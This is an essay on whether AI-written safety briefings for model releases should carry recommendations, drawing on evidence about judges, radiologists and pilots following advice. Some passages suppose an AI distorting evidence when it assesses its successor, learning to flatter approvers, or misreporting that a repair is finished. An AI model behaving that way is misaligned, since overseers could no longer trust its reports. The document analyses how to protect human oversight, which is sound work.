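Comparing a verdict with the evidence also fails if the same AI has distorted both, because they will agree. AI systems from different developers will also agree if they all start from the same faulty results. When an AI helps to assess its own successor, the company therefore has to repeat some of the tests with tools that the AI has not modified and compare the results with those in the briefing, whether or not the briefing ends with a recommendation.

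## How often human approvers depart from recommendations

Opponents of recommendations expect approvers to sign whatever the AI recommends. Supporters reply that people in authority routinely overrule their advisers. Courts and hospitals have collected evidence on this for decades, because judges and radiologists often receive a proposed decision along with the facts. They disagree with the proposal more often than one might expect, but it can change their decisions even when it contains no new information.

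### Probation officers and judges

Before a judge sentences an offender, a probation officer often writes a report on the crime and the offender's background, ending with a proposed sentence. Campbell, McCoy and Osigweh, in Federal Probation (1990), a journal published by the US courts, collected studies of how often judges follow the proposal:

| Court | Cases | Share of recommendations that judges followed |
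|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 1966 | 500 | 93% for probation, 86% for imprisonment |
| Washington State, 1969 | 455 | 72% for probation, 27% for probation with some time in jail |
| New Zealand, 1973 | 2,786 | 86% |
| New Zealand, 1987 | 328 | 77% |
| Montreal, 1970s | 156 | 43% |

In Montreal, judges became so reluctant to follow recommendations that officers increasingly stopped making them.

Campbell and colleagues added their own study of 329 cases in Iowa, most of them felonies. In 95 of these, the judge's sentence was completely different from the one recommended. Officers recommended locking up 130 repeat offenders, and judges put 57 of them on probation instead. Campbell and colleagues suspect that plea bargains explain many of these departures, because prosecutors had often agreed to keep the offender out of prison in return for a guilty plea. An approver might likewise overrule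 an AI for a reason unrelated to its analysis, such as a launch date the company has promised a customer.

England and Wales publish annual figures on how often courts impose the sentences that probation staff propose. Probation staff issued 99,006 reports in 2024, according to *Pre-Sentence Reports* (Freund and Wolcke, 2025). In the year to March 2025, courts imposed immediate custody in 88% of the cases where the report proposed it. They followed only 56% of proposals for a fine and 47% of proposals for a community order, which offenders serve outside prison. When courts rejected a proposed community order, they nearly always chose something harsher, usually a suspended prison sentence.

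Many pre-sentence reports are not excellent, so courts may not be right to accept 88% of their proposals for custody. A longer review by Robinson and Wolcke (2025), also titled *Pre-Sentence Reports*, describes an inspection of 490 reports from 2022 and 2023. Inspectors judged fewer than half of them good enough. Oral reports, which staff can prepare in as little as an hour, did worst, with only 39% passing.

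These figures measure agreement, which would be fairly common even if judges ignored the officers. Measuring a recommendation's influence requires comparing decisions made with and without it. In a 1978 experiment that Campbell and colleagues describe, English magistrates sentenced 12 sample cases. Some magistrates received reports with a recommendation, and 46 received reports without one. The recommendations changed the sentences, and a similar experiment a year later had the same result.

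### Reports from magistrate judges

In the US federal courts, a district judge can ask a magistrate judge, a more junior member of the same court, to study a motion and recommend how to rule on it. This "report and recommendation" is probably the courts' closest equivalent to a safety briefing, because it is a long, reasoned document for one person who can accept or reject it. According to a 2019 judiciary report cited by JD Supra, a legal news site, magistrate judges made more than 45,000 of these recommendations in 12 months, over half in cases brought by prisoners.

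The number of reports is much better documented than the share that district judges adopt. *The Shadow Judiciary*, a study of ten years of requests to decide a case without a trial in the Northern District of Georgia, found that a magistrate's involvement affected who won. The effect was larger in complex cases and when the person suing had no lawyer. A magistrate's involvement should hardly matter if district judges decide afresh. But magistrates can also decide a case themselves if both sides consent, so the study does not isolate the influence of their recommendations.

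The losing side can object to these reports, and federal law then requires the district judge to decide the disputed part afresh. Every report therefore has at least one reader with a strong reason to look for mistakes. An AI's briefing would have no such reader by default, although the company could assign someone to look for mistakes.

### Risk scores in bail hearings

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. Many judges receive a computer-generated score for the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit another crime, and some also receive a recommendation based on that score. In an experiment with one widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts.

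Kentucky is especially useful here because its judges had risk scores before they had recommendations. In June 2011, a new policy recommended that judges not require money for bail if the defendant's risk was low or moderate. The scoring method stayed the same. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared how bail decisions changed in these cases and in high-risk cases, where no such recommendation applied. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, decisions not to require money rose by 50%.

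The new policy also told judges to consider the scores, so some of that increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the scores in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the rest, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. It also raised lenient decisions by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offenses who had no risk factors, even though the score was almost useless in those cases because any judge could see that the defendants were low risk.

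This comparison matters most for AI-written briefings, because the Kentucky judges already had something like "the risk is low" and the new policy added something like "release". Suppose approvers would release half of all borderline models after reading a risk rating. If they reacted in the same proportion as the judges, they would release 65% to 70% after reading a recommendation as well. Albright suspects that the recommendations worked by giving judges someone to share the blame with if a defendant committed another crime.

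Removing a recommendation may have an equally large effect. Albright cites a study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where the share of people released fell by half after its software stopped recommending release. But the agency changed its risk scores at the same time, so removing the recommendation may not have caused the whole fall.

This doesn't show that the Kentucky judges were rubber-stamping, since they may have been too strict before and the recommendation may have given them a good reason to reconsider. Recommendations that were wrong by accident provide stronger evidence. Maryland's guidelines recommend a sentence based on a worksheet, and people sometimes make arithmetic mistakes when they fill it in. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2011) used these mistakes as a natural experiment. According to Albright's summary, recommendations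 that were mistakenly too high or too low influenced the sentences, although a judge who had checked the sum would have noticed the error.

### Radiologists who trusted a fake AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) told 27 radiologists that a new AI would help them read 50 mammograms. For each one, it suggested a category on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers chose the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build the radiologists' trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 deliberately wrong.

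| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The gap between the two columns is about 37 percentage points for the most experienced group and 60 for the least experienced, so experience removes well under half of the gap. This gives an AI company little reason to expect a senior approver to be much harder to mislead than a junior one.

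When the AI's suggestion was right, a radiologist could be wrong only by rejecting it, so the left-hand column shows that all three groups rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. The same radiologists also made serious mistakes by following the AI when it was wrong.

The experiment probably makes the effect of a wrong suggestion look larger than it is. The researchers did not test how well the radiologists read mammograms without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out. Some of the gap between the two columns comes from correct suggestions improving the radiologists' accuracy, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult even without a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to hospitals because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

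*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller study that did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, in 20 brain scans, once with an AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without the AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

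The very experienced readers resisted the AI completely in this study but not in the mammography experiment. With so few readers, the difference could be due to chance. Another possible reason is that a false alarm marked on an image is easier to dismiss, because the reader can look at that spot and see whether anything is there. A wrong category for a whole mammogram gives the reader nothing specific to check. If that is the reason, approvers should be better at rejecting a mistaken recommendation to halt because of one named fault than a mistaken general recommendation to proceed.

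### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Suppose an AI recommends the right decision for 90 of 100 models. One approver reads the evidence carefully and overrules the AI five times, each time correctly. Another reads nothing and overrules it five times at random, to look independent. Both agree with the AI 95% of the time, but the first makes the right decision on 95 models and the second on about 86. Accepting every recommendation would have given the second approver 90 right decisions.

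High agreement can also come from advisers learning what the approver wants. Robinson and Wolcke warn that this may be true of probation officers, whose recommendations may match the court's decisions because they predict them well rather than because they persuade the court. *The Role of the Probation Officer in the Sentencing Process* tested this. Some earlier writers had dismissed the officers as "judicial hacks" who only guessed what the judge would do, but the study found that their recommendations had a substantial direct effect on sentences. Liberal and conservative officers also made significantly different recommendations, which is hard to explain if they were only predicting the judge's decision.

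An AI could be better at this kind of guessing than any probation officer. If the company trains it on past release decisions, or rewards it when approvers accept its advice, it may learn to recommend whatever the approver was already going to do. The approver would then seem to be accepting the AI's decisions while making every decision themselves. The recommendation would add no protection, because it would be wrong in the same cases as the approver.

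An approver may agree on easy cases and disagree on hard ones, or follow only one kind of advice. Suppose an AI recommends releasing 18 models and halting two, and the approver releases all 20. The agreement rate is 90%, but the approver has overridden both recommendations to halt. Companies that track agreement should report agreement on halt recommendations separately, as is done in the English figures for each type of sentence.

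### Telling the two apart

The most direct test is to plant a wrong recommendation, as Dratsch and colleagues did. A company could give the approver a briefing on an old model, present it as a current decision, and include a recommendation that the evidence clearly contradicts. The person running the test would have to reveal it before anyone acted on the decision. An approver who catches half of such errors would miss four in a row only about 6% of the time, so a few planted errors would be enough to identify someone who hardly checks. It would be much harder to distinguish a good approver from an excellent one this way. Approvers may also read more carefully once they know that some briefings are fake. That would improve their decisions, but the test would no longer measure how carefully they usually read.

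A company could also withhold the recommendation at random and see whether decisions change. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, developed methods for analyzing such an experiment and applied them to the first randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment. That trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, according to *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021). Interpreting an agreement rate requires a control group like this. Agreement of 70% shows almost no influence if judges would have made the recommended decision in 68% of cases without seeing the recommendation, but a very strong influence if they would have made it in only 40%.

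A court can run this test with hundreds of cases, but a developer with four releases a year would need 20 years to collect 80 decisions. A provisional decision is a practical substitute because it shows, for each release, what the approver would have done without the recommendation. If 70% of provisional decisions and 98% of final decisions match the AI's recommendation, the recommendation is changing at least 28% of decisions. Someone can then read the approver's reasons for each change.

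Those reasons can show whether an approver examined the evidence or relied on the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why trainee radiologists revised their readings after seeing an AI's assessment. When they changed the category, they sometimes said that the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An approver who writes "the attackers' notes show that a beginner could use the open route" has examined the evidence on Larch, while one who writes "the AI seems sure" probably hasn't.

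Review time is the easiest thing to measure. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the typical reader's chance of finding it fell from 71% to 39%, and readers spent less time looking at the cancer. A company could record whether the approver opened the test results and for how long. Spending only ten minutes on a briefing about thousands of tests is strong evidence of rubber-stamping. A three-day review is only weak evidence against it, because people can spend a long time looking for reasons to agree.

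### Do overrides make decisions better?

An approver who often overrules the AI is not simply accepting its recommendations, but may still be making decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether each bail judge in a large mid-Atlantic city could have released the same share of defendants with less misconduct by following the algorithm's ranking. A judge who releases 80% of defendants, for example, is compared with an algorithm that releases the 80% it ranks as safest.

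Nobody knows how the defendants in jail would have behaved if a judge had released them. The court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore used the behavior of defendants whom lenient judges released to help estimate how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points overall, or about 15%. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, but that is only about six people, since *Man and machine* gives the number of judges as 62.

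The best and worst judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so override rates would not have distinguished them. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. For instance, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also became harsher on low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else who had committed a violent crime while awaiting trial. The stronger judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

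Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and most of doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit. Expertise can therefore justify overriding a recommendation, though most people who do so seem to overestimate their expertise.

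The Iowa judges had better results when they departed from recommendations. Of the 57 offenders they put on probation against the officers' advice, 15 broke the terms or faced new charges, 22 finished successfully, and nearly all the rest were still on probation when the study ended. Some of those may have failed later. Following the advice would have meant locking up all 57 to prevent the 15 known failures. Whether that would have been justified depends on how much worse a new crime is than an unnecessary prison sentence, which is the same kind of question as how many false halts are acceptable to prevent one false approval.

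Approvers can also be selective about which recommendations they follow. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, shortly before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The judges seem to have used the algorithm to deflect blame when a mistake would have been most embarrassing.

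A judge facing an election would be embarrassed by releasing someone dangerous. An approver at an AI company may be more afraid of falling behind a competitor, which would make them more likely to follow recommendations to proceed. Overrides can also become as automatic as approvals, as when NASA's booster manager waived a launch constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger. A company that checks only whether its approver ever disagrees with the AI would not detect automatic overrides.

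### Thousands of cases or four a year

Bail hearings last minutes, and in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. An approver deciding about Larch has days and can weigh much more than risk. The extra time should make rubber-stamping less likely. Wider discretion makes it easier to reject a bad recommendation, but also to find an excuse for rejecting a good one.

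Habit may matter less in rare decisions, though it would not take many correct recommendations to form. Dratsch and colleagues showed their radiologists ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. At four releases a year, an approver would see ten recommendations in two and a half years, and the company might have replaced the AI several times by then. The approver could easily trust the newest version because older ones were right.

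Learning when to overrule the AI is also harder when decisions are rare. Judges hear about some defendants who commit new crimes, and radiologists eventually find out about some missed cancers. Even with that feedback and thousands of cases, most of the bail judges had not learned to override well. An approver will rarely find out whether an override was right. The method Angelova and colleagues used would not help, because it needs many decision-makers who are randomly assigned similar cases, and a developer has one chief executive.

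The most relevant records would come from AI developers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject, but OpenAI does not appear to publish how often this happens. Even a short list of the group's recommendations and leadership's decisions, with requests for stronger safeguards counted separately, would be better evidence about decisions to release AI models than more data on bail hearings.

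## Who answers for a decision the AI recommended

A recommendation can also affect who takes the blame when a decision goes wrong. Opponents say that an approver who releases a dangerous model on an AI's advice can blame the advice. Supporters say that approvers remain accountable if they have to explain why they followed or rejected the recommendation. That depends largely on whether the company actually asks for an explanation in both cases. If approvers have to give reasons only when they overrule the AI, it is easier to agree with it.

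No court or regulator seems to have decided who is responsible when one AI recommends releasing another. But lawmakers, courts and regulators have dealt with similar problems in lending and medicine.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output. The system's provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

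That last requirement applies particularly to systems that provide "information or recommendations" for human decisions. The EU's lawmakers evidently thought that people could rely too much on an AI even if it only gave them information. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, they also required at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

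Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for AI used in certain sensitive areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the sensitive areas include employment, education and law enforcement. Advice on releasing an AI model is not on the list, so Article 14 probably won't cover AI-written safety briefings even then.

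Critics doubt that the rule will do much to reduce automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so neglects how a system's design and the setting where it is used cause the bias. It also considers the awareness requirement hard to enforce. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Article 14 for not addressing people's tendency to trust accurate systems too much. An approver who knows about automation bias could still sign a release after a ten-minute review.

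### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It added that lenders made the decisions.

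EU data protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

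The Court worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. An approver who releases a model because an AI rated its risk "low" could likewise be unable to explain that rating.

The ruling concerns personal data, so it does not apply to the release of AI models. The European Commission proposed changes to the underlying law in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation when White & Case described them in 2026.

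The Court's reasoning is a problem for both sides. SCHUFA's score counted as the decision even though SCHUFA never told the lender to refuse the loan. A risk rating in an evidence-only briefing could count as a decision in the same way. The ruling also suggests that an approver's signature is not enough to make the decision a human one. If the approver would have decided differently without the AI's output and cannot explain why the output was right, the AI has made most of the decision.

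### A directive or something to review

A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule is closer to the dispute over briefings. Software that helps doctors make decisions can count as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. By law, the software is exempt if it meets four conditions, two of which concern the data it uses. The other two are that it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, and that the professional can "independently review the basis" for them instead of relying mainly on the software.

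FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Software can be exempt if it lists treatment options, even if it ranks them, but not if it gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". If the same rule applied to Larch, an AI could put "release on the planned date" at the top of a ranked list but could not write "Proceed", though a busy approver might not notice much difference.

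The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software may suggest a particular approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it with the current version on 29 January. Its website still listed the January guidance as final in September.

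Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has changed what it enforces without changing how it reads the law. The FDA also hasn't said how developers should decide whether only one option is appropriate. That would often be the hardest question for a safety briefing, since the two writers who disagree about Larch would each say their own option was the appropriate one.

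Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* notes that the FDA also no longer treats urgency as a reason for software to fail the condition about recommendations. But urgency still counts against software under the condition about independent review, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check. Software that suggests a care plan for chronic back pain can therefore benefit from the relaxed policy, but software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury cannot.

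An approver with an hour to decide whether to withdraw a model may need a recommendation most, but has the least chance of checking it. This is a problem for the many opponents of recommendations who accept them in emergencies as a compromise. A company that allows recommendations in emergencies should probably have someone review the decision soon afterwards.

### Does having to answer for a decision make people check?

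Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows that people often don't check the AI even when they can, though rules about oversight assume they will. In one experiment, 80 students did a simplified flying task that included watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that alerted them to events and told them how to respond. The aid was right 94% of the time, and the students knew that it could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

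Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions. They guessed that the aid was right only about 82% of the time, so they did not have exaggerated faith in it. Despite these errors, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89% compared with 84%.

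In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether holding students accountable for their work would reduce automation bias. Students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. What someone has to answer for may therefore matter a lot, and an approver who answers mainly for meeting the launch date has little reason to look for errors in the briefing.

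A smaller study found something similar. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes unless they were accountable for their performance. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins cites earlier findings that accountability can reduce bias and improve performance, but notes that surprisingly little research has looked at accountability in work with automation.

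Approvers are probably more like professional pilots than students, and the evidence from pilots is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and those pilots may have been more careful anyway. A chief executive is already accountable for many decisions, so signing one more approval might not change much unless somebody will read the reasons given with it.

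Many researchers also think it is better to hold people accountable for how they decide than for how things turn out. Fear of a bad result can make people think less carefully and stick to a failing plan. Results are a particularly poor way to judge decisions about model releases, where a good outcome may be luck.

### Why a cautious doctor might follow the AI

Accountability can also push people towards the AI's answer if they expect more blame for overruling it than for following it. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors have some reason to expect this.

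In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care brought the doctor no similar advantage.

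Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in radiology, in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and whose patient had sued. The share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

| Case | The AI also missed it | The AI found it |
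|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but disagreeing with the AI made it look worse. Agreeing with the AI gave no clear protection compared with having no AI. A radiologist who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to report anything the AI flags, even when it looks like a false alarm. Telling people how often the AI raised false alarms cut the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8% in the brain-bleed case, but made less difference in the lung-cancer case.

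If people judge approvers in the same way, approvers would indeed risk serious blame for overriding a recommendation to halt. A recommendation to proceed might protect them from blame less than opponents fear. That is another argument for letting an AI recommend only halts, though this policy would also make needless halts harder to overrule. The company could reduce that problem by recording how often the AI's earlier warnings were false alarms.

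However, approvers may follow a recommendation to proceed because they expect it to protect them, whether or not it would. The Kentucky judges may have set more defendants free for a similar reason. Also, mock jurors read a short description instead of sitting through a trial, and an approver may worry more about the board or a regulator than about a jury.

The incentives differ in another way too. A patient with a missed brain bleed can sue, but nobody can show what would have happened if a company had released a model it held back. An approver who wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore prefer to halt when in doubt. An approver who is more afraid of losing customers has the opposite incentive, and no published experiment seems to show which fear is stronger.

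### The moral crumple zone

Someone can also be blamed for an outcome they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

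One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Many people blamed the operators for misunderstanding what was happening, although their instruments had misled them.

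An approver could have the same problem with a briefing. Suppose the AI writes that engineers have closed the remaining route around Larch's filter, when they have only submitted a repair. The approver releases Larch, and attackers use the route. If the approver had no time to check and nobody to ask, blaming them would do little to prevent the next accident. The company would have to fix how the AI confirms repairs.

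Leaving out the recommendation could make this unfairness worse. If the briefing includes a recommendation to proceed, an investigator can at least see that the AI influenced the decision. If it includes only evidence, the release looks like the approver's free choice, even if the AI left out a result that would have changed it. Opponents of recommendations want the approver to be responsible for the decision, which is fair only if the approver had a real chance to find out what the AI left out.

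A chief executive has more power than an operator in a control room, and can postpone the release, order more tests or hire people to check the AI's work. A chief executive who set the deadline can't reasonably complain about a lack of time. The person most at risk may be a less senior employee who has to sign off the AI's briefing before it reaches the chief executive. If that employee can't delay the release, their signature mainly protects the people above them.

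### What should the approver sign?

An approver is answerable only if somebody else can later see what they knew, what they decided and why. "Approved in line with the AI's recommendation" fails this test, and so does "approved after reviewing the evidence". A useful record would have to contain more, and some of it depends on the type of briefing:

| Part of the record | Evidence-only briefing | Briefing with a recommendation |
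|---|---|---|
| What the AI contributed | The briefing, the AI version and its instructions | The same, plus every version of the recommendation |
| What the approver checked | The original results they read and anything they asked staff to confirm | The same, plus the facts on which the recommendation depends |
| The decision and its reasons | Which options they considered and why they accepted the remaining risk | The same, plus their provisional decision and why they followed or rejected the AI |
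| Objections | Any from staff or outsiders, with a reply | The same, plus any from whoever adopted the recommendation |

Both records also need a name, a date, and any conditions, with someone responsible for each condition. The FDA's guidance recommends telling doctors how developers tested the software, which data it needs, and whether any of that data is missing for a particular patient. An approver should similarly know how well the AI has done on old models with known problems, and which planned tests are unfinished.

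A good record for Larch could be quite short:

> I am holding Larch until engineers close the remaining route around the filter. Before reading the recommendation, I had decided to release Larch on the planned date, and the AI recommended the same. I then read the attackers' notes, which show that a beginner could use the route in five minutes. The recommendation omits this. I think 14 days of that exposure would be worse than a delay of up to 14 days. The head of security will confirm the repair by repeating the attack.

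A reader can disagree with almost every sentence in the briefing. They could try the attack themselves, or argue that the delay would do more harm than the exposure. They can also see if the recommendation left out an important fact, and noticing this would help the company improve the AI.

The record for an evidence-only briefing is simpler because the approver has no advice to accept or reject. But the approver has to explain the decision more fully. If they write only "the benefits justify the risk", there is no recommendation to show what they might have been thinking. Supporters are therefore right that a recommendation can make a choice more visible, but only if the approver has to give reasons for following it as well as for rejecting it. A company can get most of the same visibility from an evidence-only briefing by requiring proper reasons.

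Approvers may dislike writing out their reasons. Mastrianni and colleagues mention ophthalmologists who objected to the extra steps in a decision aid that asked them to justify certain decisions. That complaint is reasonable in a clinic with dozens of patients a day, but much less so for a few model releases a year. A more serious risk is that the approver will ask an AI to write the reasons. They would probably sound excellent, and nobody could tell from reading them whether the approver had thought of any of them. To check, a board member could ask the approver to explain the decision aloud, without the document.

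Mastrianni and colleagues also recommend clear policies on responsibility and liability when people adopt AI tools. For a safety briefing, the company should decide in advance who answers for errors in the test results, errors in the AI's summary, and the decision itself. The approver should always answer for the decision, but should answer for the errors only if they had the time and authority to have someone check for them.

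### What an outside reviewer can catch

Directors and regulators may not know enough to judge an approver's reasons, so outside experts can help. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report in 2026 and found that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR also objected to how Anthropic had used a survey about its employees' use of the model. The sample was too small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier METR research had shown that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

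METR also thought the argument had a larger gap. Anthropic had considered whether its models could fully automate research, but not whether they could greatly speed it up before then. An approver could check every number in a briefing and still miss a problem like that.

Yet METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because evidence that appeared after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic originally presented. It also found several problems in Anthropic's reasoning that could matter more with a stronger model, and anyone judging the company only by the result would have missed them.

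The miscounted response also shows why reviewers need the original data. The same mistake could appear in a briefing with or without a recommendation, and someone who saw only the finished document could not notice it. METR reviewed the report after the model was in use, so its criticism could make Anthropic answer for the decision and improve the next one, but could not inform the original release.

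Anthropic's current policy provides for more outside scrutiny. Reviewers in a full external review must have no financial interest in the company, receive a report with almost no redactions, and publish their views on its evidence and reasoning. Anthropic will ask them to publish within 30 days, and eventually wants reviews finished before the board sees the report. For now, the policy requires a full review only if a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

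When the approvers send their decision and the internal feedback to the board, the policy does not explicitly require them to say which objections they rejected and why. If an AI wrote one of those objections or recommended the release, the board would see the advice and the decision but might not learn how the advice affected the decision. If the approvers also had to explain this in a signed page of reasons, outside reviewers could assess their judgment as well as the report.
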